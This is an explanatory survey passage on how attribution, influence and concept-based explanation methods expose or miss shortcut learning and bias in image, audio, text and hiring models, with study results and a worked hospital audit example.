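Influence methods connect a model's behaviour to the examples it learned from. The simplest is to remove one training example, train the model again and compare the results. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, define the leave-one-out influence of a training example z on a test case t as

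influence(z, t) = error on t without z − error on t with z

If the error on t is 0.9 without the example and 0.4 with it, the influence is 0.5, so the example helped. A negative influence means the example made the answer worse. An auditor could take a qualified applicant whom the hiring network rejected and look for the past decisions with the most negative influence on that case.

Doing this for each of 10,000 training examples requires 10,001 trained models, which is impractical for a large network. Hammoudeh and Lowd compare several alternatives:

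| Method | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Downsampling | Trains many models on random subsets, and compares those that included the example with those that didn't | Still needs many models |
| Shapley value of an example | Averages the example's effect over all possible subsets of the data | Exact calculation needs a number of models that doubles with each added example |
| Influence functions | Estimate the effect of removal from the finished model's gradients | Assume mathematical conditions that deep networks don't meet |
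| TracIn | Adds up how far training steps on the example also reduced the error on the test case | Needs copies of the model saved during training |

These methods are better at finding a few damaging examples than at explaining a bias that comes from a pattern across many examples. If 500 successful applicants in the data went to University10, removing any one of them will hardly change the weight the model gives to university, but removing all 500 might eliminate it. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related examples often have a much larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and that most research has looked at single examples. Another problem is that the random seed can affect a given answer more than removing one example does.

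### Shortcuts that explanations exposed

In the best-known discovery of this kind, Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Both were very accurate on test pictures. In pictures of horses, LRP highlighted the horse and its rider for one classifier, a neural network. For the other, an older type of classifier, it highlighted the lower left corner of some pictures, where a line of text named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag, which nobody had noticed.

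The researchers then cut the tag out of horse pictures. This greatly weakened the older classifier's output for "horse" but left the neural network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's prediction changed from car to horse.

The wolf classifier that relied on snow, which people often mention alongside the horses, was deliberately biased to demonstrate an explanation method. That method, LIME, hides parts of an input and fits a simple weighted sum to the changes in the output. In 2016 its developers trained the classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, and LIME's explanations highlighted the snow.

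The earlier example of hospital markers on chest X-rays comes from a real discovery in 2018. Researchers used class activation maps, which score each region of an image by how strongly the network's final image features in that region support its answer. The maps highlighted the metal tokens that staff place at the edge of an X-ray. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (2026) still lists hospital identifiers and scanner properties among the factors that influence medical imaging models.

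Finding a shortcut this way depends on someone looking at the right maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which sorts a large number of maps into groups:

1. Use LRP to make a map for every image in a category.
2. Measure how similar each pair of maps is, and link the similar ones in a graph.
3. Calculate the graph's eigenvalues. Large gaps between them suggest that the maps fall into distinct groups, and roughly how many.
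4. Sort the maps into groups and have a person inspect each one.

Delzer and Bender give a simple example with handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red. The maps form two clusters, one for zeros the model recognises by colour and one for those it recognises by shape.

SpRAy found that the older classifier used four strategies on the horse pictures. The classifier responded to a horse with its rider, to hurdles and other riding equipment, to the tag in upright pictures, and to the tag in wide ones. SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they looked through its maps by hand. They had padded the edges of pictures to make them square, and on pictures of aeroplanes the padding was usually plain blue because it continued the sky. The network had learned to use this padding, and changing the padding style strongly affected its output.

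A later paper, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), adapts SpRAy to larger datasets by plotting each map as a point on a plane, with similar maps close together. A person must still decide which clusters reflect shortcuts.

### Why a suspected shortcut needs a test

The evidence about the horse tag would be much weaker without the tests that cut the tag out of an image and added it to a picture of a Ferrari. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found that five popular attribution methods highlight a watermark whether or not the model has learned to use it. When two features usually appear together, such as a hurdle and the rider above it, an attribution can also highlight the wrong one.

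An auditor can test for a learned bias by changing the suspected feature while keeping the correct answer the same. For the hiring network, the auditor could replace University10 with another university on a thousand applications and record the average change in score. The auditor should also replace one ordinary university with another. If those swaps change the scores just as much, the network is sensitive to any change in that field rather than to University10 in particular.

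Changing the input can also mislead the auditor. Covering part of a photograph with a grey square creates a picture unlike any in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. If the output stays the same, the model may have used another clue instead, such as an alumni club that reveals an applicant's university.

Researchers can also change the model, for example by suppressing one of its internal features. The equivalent control is to suppress randomly chosen features.

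Either test can show that the output depends on a feature, but not that a correlation in the training data caused this dependence. Showing the cause requires retraining the model on data without the correlation and checking whether the dependence disappears.

### A correlation in the data that the model may not use

Recent methods build such tests into the search. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, studied classifiers trained on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when it contains the word "never". A classifier could use this as a shortcut, but the figure describes only the data. UNMASK checks the classifier:

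1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests superficial patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. The software keeps the patterns that have a statistically significant link to a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
3. It checks whether the classifier gives that label too often when the pattern is present and the label is wrong.
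4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The pattern's own code confirms the removal, and a different language model checks that the answer is still correct.
5. The software calculates the average change in the classifier's probability for the label:

Δp = p(label | rewritten text) − p(label | original text)

If the probability falls clearly and significantly, the classifier was using the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten patterns on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models they trained on the same data. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. Neither used the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when it was present. Someone looking only at the data would have ranked it among the most dangerous shortcuts.

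The researchers also ran UNMASK on film reviews, where it should find no shortcuts. Many words are strongly linked to positive or negative reviews, but the classifier is supposed to use them as evidence. If a rewrite replaces one expression of delight with another, the classifier's answer should stay the same. None of the 13 patterns they could test had a significant effect. This is reassuring, though it comes from a single training run on each of two datasets.

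In a collection of online comments, UNMASK found patterns containing terms for six of the eight identities the benchmark tracks, missing only "male" and "female". It had no information about which comments mentioned which group. Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to build a balanced set of examples and retrained BERT's last layer on it. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% other researchers had reached with groups labelled by hand.

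UNMASK can find only patterns that a short piece of code can detect, which excludes tone and most differences of topic. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct answer. The software also often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each one.

### Looking for shortcuts in a network's mistakes

A network that relies on the background will tend to miss waterbirds on land and to mistake landbirds near water for waterbirds. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, use such mistakes to find shortcuts in a trained image classifier. Their method needs test images with class labels, but nobody has to label the backgrounds or suspect that the classifier relies on them.

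Their method first breaks the network's activations on small patches of the images into ten recurring components, or concepts, one of which might respond to sea and another to feathers. For each misclassified image, it then moves the activations, a, one step in the direction that reduces the error:

a′ = a − d × (gradient of the error)

where d is the size of the step. If the sea concept switches on when the method corrects a missed waterbird, and off when it corrects a landbird that the network took for a waterbird, the network was probably relying on the sea. The bias score is the average of two shares:

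bias score = ½ × (share of missed cases where the concept switches on + share of false alarms where it switches off)

Each share is a net figure, so a change in the opposite direction counts against it. With shares of 0.7 and 0.6, the score is 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat anything above 0.55 as a shortcut. They chose this cut-off after comparing scores with the known backgrounds in Waterbirds, so it may not suit a new dataset.

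The researchers tested the suspected concepts by removing them from the network's activations without retraining it. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group rose from 45.9% to 63.8%, whereas removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. On CelebA's blond-hair task, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, compared with an average of 45.4% for random removal, but the results varied so much between runs that this comparison is far less convincing.

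In CelebA, the known shortcut is gender, but the concepts that the method found matched the gender labels only weakly. Judging by the pictures that activated them most, these concepts seemed to respond to the length and shape of hair. These features may describe what the network uses more accurately than "gender" does. Or the method may be unable to represent gender because it looks at small patches, and gender shows in many parts of a face at once. The method also needs a fair number of mistakes to analyze, and a very accurate network would make few.

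### Grouping image regions and naming sounds

A single attribution map averaged over a whole dataset can hide shortcuts that affect only some of the images. Achara and colleagues instead look for recurring regions when the auditor already has an attribute in mind, such as sex. They train two extra networks on balanced data, one to do the original task and one to predict the attribute, and compare the attribution maps of both with those of the audited network. If the audited network's map resembles the attribute network's map even after they account for its resemblance to the task network's map, the regions responsible are possible shortcuts. They then sort the images into eight groups by where these regions lie.

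In one experiment, researchers trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on data where 90% of the X-rays with fluid came from women and 90% of those without came from men. The suspected shortcuts were around the breast shadow and below the lungs, while the regions relevant to the task were in the lungs.

Achara and colleagues tested the regions by covering them up. With one type of network on bird pictures, covering the task regions lowered accuracy by 26.5 percentage points, covering random regions lowered it by 8.7, and covering the suspected shortcuts raised it by 1.3. But on tissue samples from different medical centres, covering the suspected shortcuts made the network perform worse, perhaps because differences in staining affect the whole image rather than a particular region.

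They also weakened the shortcut regions inside the networks and strengthened the task regions. For a transformer trained on the X-rays, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of the four combinations of sex and diagnosis fell from 36.9 points to 16.6 after five rounds of adjustment, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. But the balanced network, which the method requires, had a difference of only about 10 points. Anyone who can use this method to repair a network could use the balanced network instead, so the method is mainly useful for showing where the shortcuts are.

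A heatmap is even harder to interpret for sound than for images. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) turn such explanations into words. They silence short segments of a recording to see which ones affect the classifier's output, and keep only the most important 10%. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and a text model condenses the descriptions of 30 recordings into a few concepts for each category. The researchers keep a concept only if it came from the descriptions of at least three of the six models.

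The researchers trained one classifier on applause that always came with laughter and another on applause without it. They did the same for dogs with clocks, birds with wind, cars with men's speech, and liquids with women's speech. Then they tested the first classifier of each pair on recordings without the accompanying sound. Four of the five performed significantly worse. The largest drop was for liquids, where recall, averaged over liquids and everything else, fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The dog classifier did as well without the clock, so it had not learned to rely on it.

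The method clearly identified three of the four shortcuts: laughter, male speech and speaking. For birds with wind, it produced only "continuous sound". None of these concepts appeared for the classifiers trained on clean data.

The dog recordings suggest that the method describes what the classifier uses, not just what the recordings contain. Every dog recording contained a clock, but the method's explanations never included it. The applause recordings are less useful here because they all contained laughter, so a method that merely described the recordings would have included laughter too. However, a single case is weak evidence, and a clock may be harder to hear than a laugh.

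### Can explanations make a hate-speech filter fairer?

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested three uses of explanations besides finding shortcuts: finding individual biased predictions, choosing the fairest of several models, and training a fairer model. The study used models that detect hate speech and compared 16 versions of common attribution methods on comments that mentioned a race, gender or religion but contained no slurs.

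They measure bias in a single prediction with a counterfactual, replacing the word for one group with the word for another, such as "black" with "white", and recording how much the model's probability changes. They then check whether this change is larger when an attribution method gives the group word a higher score. If it is, the method can pick out biased predictions.

The best methods could show a bias the model had learned, but others were nearly useless. The table gives six methods' correlations for race in BERT and in Qwen3-4B, a newer and larger language model. The last two columns come from a small study with people. Occlusion removes a word and records how the output changes. Attention uses the weights with which the model combines words. Input × gradient multiplies the numbers that represent a word inside the model by the output's sensitivity to them. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley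 values. "Size only" means the score ignores whether the word pushed the output up or down.

| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B | People's ratings of bias | Ease of interpretation (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, size only | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Input × gradient, size only | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Input × gradient | 0.30 | 0.17 | −0.08 | 2.4 |
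| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

Occlusion has an advantage in this test because removing a group word is much like replacing it. The correlations are also considerably lower for the newer model, where even the best method leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Still, the attributions identified biased predictions better than language models did when asked to judge. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B which of its own 4,000 predictions relied on bias, it picked 86, and those were less biased on average than the rest. A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, did better. The predictions it picked changed by 4.4 percentage points on average when the group changed, compared with 2.4 for the others. The half of the predictions with the highest scores from a gradient method changed by 5.0 points on average, and the other half by 0.1.

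Explanations did not help in choosing a fair model. Swapping the group words in a few hundred comments and measuring the change in each model's output was more reliable than picking the model with the lowest average attribution score for those words, and it usually took fewer resources. Wang and colleagues suspect that training a model to be fairer also changes how attribution methods behave on it, so that scores from different models aren't comparable.

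In training, the explanations were more useful. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for relying on group words:

total loss = task loss + α × average attribution to group words

where α sets the strength of the penalty. This often narrowed the gaps between groups with little loss of accuracy, but not every gap. With one method, the difference between Black and white people in the share of toxic comments that BERT missed fell from 8.9 percentage points to 2.1. The difference in the share of harmless comments that it wrongly flagged rose from 1.0 to 3.3, even in the versions chosen to keep that difference small.

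Penalising a model's attributions during training could also hide its bias from the attribution method used. Wang and colleagues found some sign of this. Attention became much worse at revealing bias in models trained with a penalty on attention, but occlusion still worked well. A developer who trains with one method should therefore probably check the result with another.

In the human study, six annotators saw 48 comments that the models had classified correctly. They looked at explanations from three methods at a time and rated how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings matched the measured bias best when they used the size-only version of occlusion. The explanations they found easiest to interpret, from the size-only version of input × gradient, were among the least helpful. Four of the six said that explanations without a direction helped them more.

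The study is small. Its annotators also never rated bias from the comment and the prediction alone, so they might have done just as well without an explanation.

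## When do explanations miss a bias, or report one that is not there?

Explanations tend to miss a bias when nobody suspects it or when people can't easily see it in the input. They can also suggest a bias that isn't there, because attribution methods sometimes highlight features that the model doesn't use.

The horse tag and the hospital tokens show that explanations can expose a shortcut, but not how often they do. A shortcut that every explanation missed would probably never appear in a paper. Researchers measure these failures by planting a shortcut in the training data, confirming that a model has learned it, and checking whether the explanations reveal it.

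### Planted tags, stripes and blur

In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran such a test on three tasks: estimating bone age from X-rays of children's hands, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one category. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

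To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images that lacked it and that the model had placed in other categories. The spurious score is the share of these images that the model then moved to the marked category. If 90 of 100 X-rays switch to "pre-puberty" when the tag is added, the score is 0.90. They called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and category.

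They then compared the explanations in three ways:

- **Known signal:** When the image contains the signal, how closely does the spurious model's explanation match one that highlights only the signal?
- **Cause for concern:** When the image doesn't contain the signal, how similar are the explanations from a spurious and a normal model? If they are nearly identical, ordinary images give no warning.
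- **False alarm:** When the image contains the signal, how similar are the explanations from the two models? If they are very similar, a normal model may appear to rely on the signal.

A high score is good on the first measure and bad on the other two. For attribution maps, Adebayo and colleagues treat a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives their results for the hand X-rays. All four methods use gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in each pixel.

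| Signal and measure | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

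The maps highlighted the tag when it was there but hardly ever the blur, even though the models relied heavily on both. Guided backpropagation was best at finding the tag but most prone to false alarms. Even for normal models, the similarity between the maps of tagged X-rays and a map highlighting only the tag was 0.46 to 0.61. This fits Clark and colleagues' finding that attribution methods highlight a watermark whether or not the model uses it.

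The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning of an unknown tag, yet three of the four scores are low, which means the two models' maps differed. But an auditor usually has only one model and so can't make this comparison. Two normal models with different random seeds might also produce different maps, so a difference alone doesn't indicate a shortcut.

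The other types of explanation had similar limits. TCAV tests one named concept at a time. When the researchers tested for the tag, the stripes and the blur, it detected the first two but did poorly on the blur. When they tested only for the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, TCAV's results for the spurious and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. TCAV did produce fewer false alarms than the maps.

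The researchers also used influence functions to rank the training images that most affected an output. For a tagged X-ray, the spurious model's top-ranked images included more tagged ones, but an auditor would first have to choose a tagged X-ray. A common quality check counts how many top-ranked images belong to the same category as the test image. The spurious models did better on this check, so it could give an auditor false confidence in them.

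### Could people spot the faulty models?

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to assess dog-breed classifiers. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

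| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the spurious models. With one, only the people who saw TCAV results did.

The explanations may still have had some effect. Among people without a warning, those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious models one point below the normal ones, while those who saw no explanation gave both a 4. Seeing influential training images lowered people's ratings of both kinds of model, so it made them more suspicious but no better at telling the models apart. But a one-point difference isn't strong evidence, because people who had a warning but no explanation rated the spurious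 models higher than the normal ones.

For visible signals, Adebayo and colleagues advise auditors to start with one they suspect the model uses. If they suspect the hospital tag, they should examine X-rays that contain it and ask for an explanation of the category the tag may indicate.

### Traces that a computer can detect

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations contain more information about unknown shortcuts than these results suggest. They also criticise the three measures. In a test on simple drawings of hearts and ovals, they made ideal maps, which highlighted a planted stripe exactly, and maps of pure noise. The ideal maps scored 1.000 on the known-signal measure, but the noise maps still scored 0.965.

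This criticism may apply less to the X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues estimated that two images of random noise have a similarity below 0.001, so a score of 0.65 is far above what chance would produce. More generally, the measures use different units for maps, concepts and training examples, so they can't show which type of explanation works best.

Cardozo and colleagues propose a single score instead:

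1. Train 100 models with a planted shortcut and 100 without it, all from different starting weights.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train a classifier to tell which kind of model an explanation came from.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 30 models of each kind. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and 0.5 is chance.

When the shortcut was a small square, the score was 0.80 for attribution maps, 0.89 for influential training examples and 0.72 for concepts. The classifier often succeeded even on images without the square. When those images came from the category that the square marked, the scores were 0.84, 0.94 and 0.65, in the same order.

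The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Cardozo and colleagues agree that people often can't see the information their classifier uses. The classifier also learned from 140 models that the researchers had already sorted into faulty and normal, and an auditor who doesn't know the shortcut can't build such a collection. The papers do disagree about images without the signal, where Adebayo and colleagues found no usable warning and Cardozo and colleagues found a detectable difference. The low cause-for-concern scores are compatible with both findings, since maps can differ in ways that mean nothing to the person looking at them.

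### Newer searches for unknown shortcuts

Sorting many attribution maps into groups might reveal what a person would miss in a single map. Delzer and Bender's April 2026 reproducibility study tested SpRAy, a method that does this, under difficult conditions. Most of their datasets had only 1,000 images for training and validation, and the rarest combinations of label and shortcut each made up 1% of them. For example, where most smiling people had a bold watermark, only eight training images showed a smiling person with a faint one.

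SpRAy worked well only when the shortcut was simple. It sorted pictures of coloured squares almost perfectly by background brightness. In one set of faces, where the shortcut was a watermark's boldness, SpRAy assigned 30 images to one of the rare groups, but only 20% of them belonged there. When the shortcut was the person's gender, SpRAy produced no usable groups.

SpRAy sometimes found a different pattern from the one Delzer and Bender were looking for. It grouped some tissue images by a black bar that covered part of the picture, and some faces by background colour. These may have been real shortcuts that arose by chance in the small samples, but Delzer and Bender didn't test whether the models used them.

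Even the successes depended on knowing what to look for. Automatic sorting almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers tried many settings and drew the boundaries by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't know about the shortcut could get the same results. This supports Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion, at least for small datasets with very rare exceptions.

The audio method described earlier is more encouraging, since Bolaños and colleagues found most of the learned shortcuts without telling the software what to look for. But the software also listed "beep" and "explosion" as concepts for the applause classifier trained on clean data. The audio-language models had mislabelled applause as an explosion, and the beeps were probably music that the editing had cut off abruptly. An auditor who didn't know that this classifier was clean might have suspected a shortcut. Bolaños and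 colleagues suggest that unexpected concepts can reveal real, unplanned shortcuts, but confirming one would take a further test.

The quick check that Ravuru and Srivastava run before they rewrite any text could also miss a shortcut. It uses the training data, and a model may have memorised the training examples in which the pattern points to the wrong label. One of Delzer and Bender's networks classified every training image of coloured squares correctly, including the rare combinations. On new images, its accuracy on the worst combination was 1.8%.

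### Why explanations help more with repairs

Delzer and Bender also compared five ways to repair a model that relies on a shortcut, and the methods based on explanations generally did better. The table averages their results over nine versions of the datasets, giving equal weight to each combination of label and shortcut.

| Method | Uses explanations? | What it does | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
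| No repair | – | – | 64.7% |
| Deep feature reweighting | No | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers of each combination | 68.8% |
| Group DRO | No | Gives more weight to combinations with high error | 71.3% |
| P-ClArC | Yes | Removes the shortcut's direction from the activations | 75.2% |
| RR-ClArC | Yes | Penalises the network for responding to that direction | 78.9% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | Yes | Adds corrected counterfactual images to the training data | 84.1% |

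The most successful method changes each image just enough to flip the network's answer. An expert then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If the network switches from "not smiling" to "smiling" only because the watermark became bolder, the expert says the person still isn't smiling. The changed image is then added to the training data with its original label.

These results are consistent with the poor results for detection, because the repair methods received information that an auditor often lacks. The counterfactual method used a second network, trained on balanced data, in place of the expert. The other four methods had correct labels for the shortcut in each image. When the labels came from SpRAy instead, the repairs were usually less effective. On images of ovarian follicles, RR-ClArC's accuracy fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the unrepaired network's 72.5%.

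The comparison may also favour the counterfactual method, which Bender helped to develop. Deep feature reweighting works best with new data, but here it had to reuse images that the network had mostly memorised.

### How the reference data change an explanation

A Shapley value compares an applicant with the average of some reference data, often a sample of the training data. Suppose a hiring model adds 0.3 to the score of anyone who went to a favoured university. A graduate's Shapley value for university is then

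0.3 × (1 − share of graduates in the reference data)

If 10% of the people in the reference data graduated from that university, the value is 0.27. If 90% did, it is 0.03. The model is the same, and changing the applicant's university would change the score by 0.3 in both cases.

An auditor who used past recruits as the reference data could therefore miss the bias. If most recruits came from the favoured university, that university would appear to have hardly any effect on a successful graduate's score. With the same reference data, university would get a value of −0.27 for a rejected applicant from elsewhere, which the auditor would find much harder to overlook.

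Averaging over many applicants doesn't solve the problem. Developers often rank features by the average size of their Shapley values, ignoring the sign. If the applicants have the same mix of universities as the reference data, that average is 0.054 when graduates make up 10% or 90% of them, and 0.15 when they make up half. A shortcut that benefits a small group can therefore rank low even if it decides the outcome for everyone in that group.

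Integrated gradients have a similar weakness. The method compares an image with a baseline, which is often black, and multiplies each pixel's score by its difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets a score of zero however much the network relies on it. If a network had learned to use the black bar in the tissue images, the map would leave the bar blank. Adebayo and colleagues used a black baseline and note that the choice is controversial.

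The pictures that define a TCAV concept can also be biased. In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Tong and Kagal (2020) collected pictures of men and women to test classifiers for gender bias, and noticed that most of the people in them were white. The resulting scores measured race and gender together, which raised the scores for volleyball players but not for basketball players.

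### Some methods favour certain words and positions

An attribution can also reflect a bias in the attribution method. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained two language models, BERT and ModernBERT, on random strings of 20 words or punctuation marks with random labels. There was no pattern to learn, so each position should have received the top attribution score about equally often over thousands of strings.

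In one test, Kamp and colleagues used strings containing only full stops and commas, and measured how far the top scores departed from an even spread across positions, on a scale from 0 to 1. For ModernBERT, the figure was 0.66 for the plain gradient, which strongly favoured the start of the text, compared with 0.16 for integrated gradients and 0.07 for LIME. At least some of this difference must come from the methods, because they were explaining the same models, though a model may itself respond slightly more to some positions.

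An explanation method that favours the start of a text could mislead someone who audits a hiring model. Résumés usually begin with the applicant's name, so the method could make the model appear to rely on names when it doesn't.

Two standard checks failed to reveal the problem. One removes the highlighted word, the other removes everything else, and both measure how much the output changes. The output barely changed in either case, so every explanation method scored close to zero.

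The preferences were generally weaker when the models had something to learn. Kamp and colleagues trained the models to recognise texts about cause and effect, and presented each set of three sentences in all six orders. BERT's top scores still fell slightly more often on the last sentence.

Comparing several explanation methods may help identify a biased one. In the random tests, the method that disagreed most with the others on position was also the most biased towards particular positions in all six comparisons. The same was true for particular words or punctuation marks in four of six. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence that they are unbiased, since they could share the same bias.

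### Explanations can be less faithful for some groups

Some methods explain a complicated model by building a simpler one that imitates it. Fidelity measures how well the simpler model matches the original, for example by the share of cases in which they give the same answer. Average fidelity can be high even when fidelity for a small group is low.

*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured fidelity, which is how closely a simpler model used as an explanation matches the original model's predictions. The original models predicted income, success in the bar exam, death in intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups and was up to 21% below average for disadvantaged groups. Training the simpler models on balanced data or giving more weight to poorly explained cases narrowed some of the gaps but didn't close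 them.

They also proved exactly when an imitation preserves the difference between two groups' approval rates:

gap in the imitation − gap in the original = average error for group 1 − average error for group 2

If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, an error is the imitation's answer minus the original's. The imitation's approval rate for a group is therefore the original's rate plus the average error for that group. Subtracting one group's rate from the other's shows that the imitation's gap in approval rates equals the original's gap plus the difference between the two groups' average errors.

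Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, while the imitation used to explain it approves 60% and 55%. The imitation's approval rate is correct for men but 10 percentage points too high for women, so a gap of 15 points looks like one of 5. Conversely, if the model approves half of each group but the imitation approves 50% of men and 40% of women, the explanation shows a bias that the model doesn't have.

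If the imitation wrongly approves as many women as it wrongly rejects, the errors cancel out and it gives the right gap, even though it is wrong about many individual women. An explanation can therefore be reliable for comparing groups and still mislead people who use it to understand their own cases.

In a simulation, Balagopalan and colleagues found that larger differences in fidelity could make people's decisions less accurate for some groups than for others. Krzysztof Gajos, an outside researcher quoted in MIT News' *In bias we trust?*, puts the difference in decision quality at around 1 percentage point but warns that small differences can add up.

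*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, lists further sources of unequal explanations, including unbalanced data and differences in people's ability to act on the advice they receive. For instance, two rejected applicants may both learn that they need a higher income, but one may find it much harder to earn more. According to the survey, no existing measure shows whether all groups can understand and act on explanations equally well.

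### What an explanation can't settle

Even an accurate explanation doesn't show how much harm a bias does. Tong and Kagal trained five networks to tell doctors from nurses, varying the gender mix in the training pictures. For each network, they examined 200 maps from Grad-CAM, which highlights influential regions of an image, and counted those that focused on features such as the face or hair. They also used TCAV to measure how differently the networks responded to pictures of men and women.

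| Training pictures | Accuracy gap, in points | Maps that suggested gender bias | TCAV difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All doctors men, all nurses women | 19.4 | 19% | 44.0 |
| Doctors 3:1 men, nurses 3:1 women | 3.7 | 20% | 37.5 |
| Balanced | 2.0 | 16% | 6.5 |
| Doctors 3:1 women, nurses 3:1 men | 9.2 | 18% | 32.5 |
| All doctors women, all nurses men | 25.9 | 19% | 34.5 |

The accuracy gap between people the training data favoured and those it didn't varied more than tenfold across the networks, while the share of maps that suggested bias stayed between 16% and 20%. TCAV distinguished the balanced network from the others but estimated the size of the gap poorly. The network with a gap of 3.7 points had a larger TCAV difference than the one with a gap of 25.9 points.

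A prediction can be correct even when its explanation suggests bias. Of the balanced network's 32 maps that suggested bias, 25 were for correct predictions. In those cases, the network may have relied mainly on the clothes and only a little on the face.

Outcomes can also be unfair when an explanation shows no bias. An attribution for the health-care algorithm discussed earlier would have given race no score and wouldn't have revealed that cost was the wrong target. Tong and Kagal also point out that people expect maps to highlight an object, so they may overlook a bias that affects the whole picture, such as lighting or image quality.

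A developer can also deliberately design a model so that common explanation methods hide its discrimination.

A model can treat people differently even when it gives them the same outcome. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two loan applicants who differ only in the group they belong to. The model approves both, but it penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. Comparing the approvals wouldn't reveal this difference, which could matter to a later applicant with more debt.

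## How do you assess whether a bias matters for one particular use?

Work out what the model's errors would do to people, then find out whether the suspected bias causes more of those errors in the deployment population. The data alone can't reveal the harm, and the results alone can't reveal the cause, so an assessment needs several steps:

1. State the decision, the people it affects and the cost of each kind of error.
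2. Describe how the data arose.
3. Screen the data for warning signs.
4. Test the model on trustworthy data from the deployment population.
5. Change the suspected cause and see whether the results change.
6. Keep checking after release.

The early steps take little effort and can make the later ones unnecessary. If the labels measure the wrong thing, as medical cost did in the health-care algorithm, there is little point in testing how well a model predicts them.

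Suppose a hospital is considering a model for detecting effusion, or fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. A company trained the model on the NIH collection. Most of the hospital's patients are 60 or over, and its doctors suspect that the model uses signs of age as a shortcut. The hospital and its numbers are imaginary, but researchers have carried out several of the checks on the NIH images.

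### State the decision and the cost of each error

Radiologists at this hospital read every X-ray, but patients may wait a day for the result. The model would move likely cases of effusion to the front of the queue. If it misses a case, that patient waits the usual day. If it raises a false alarm, everyone further back waits a few minutes longer.

Comparing these costs gives a cut-off. If a miss does k times as much harm as a false alarm, the hospital should flag a patient whose probability of effusion is p whenever

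p × k > 1 − p

which is the same as p > 1/(k + 1). If k is 10, the cut-off is 1/11, or about 0.09. A cut-off of 0.5 would treat the two errors as equally bad. The calculation assumes that the model's probabilities are right for every group, which the hospital still has to check.

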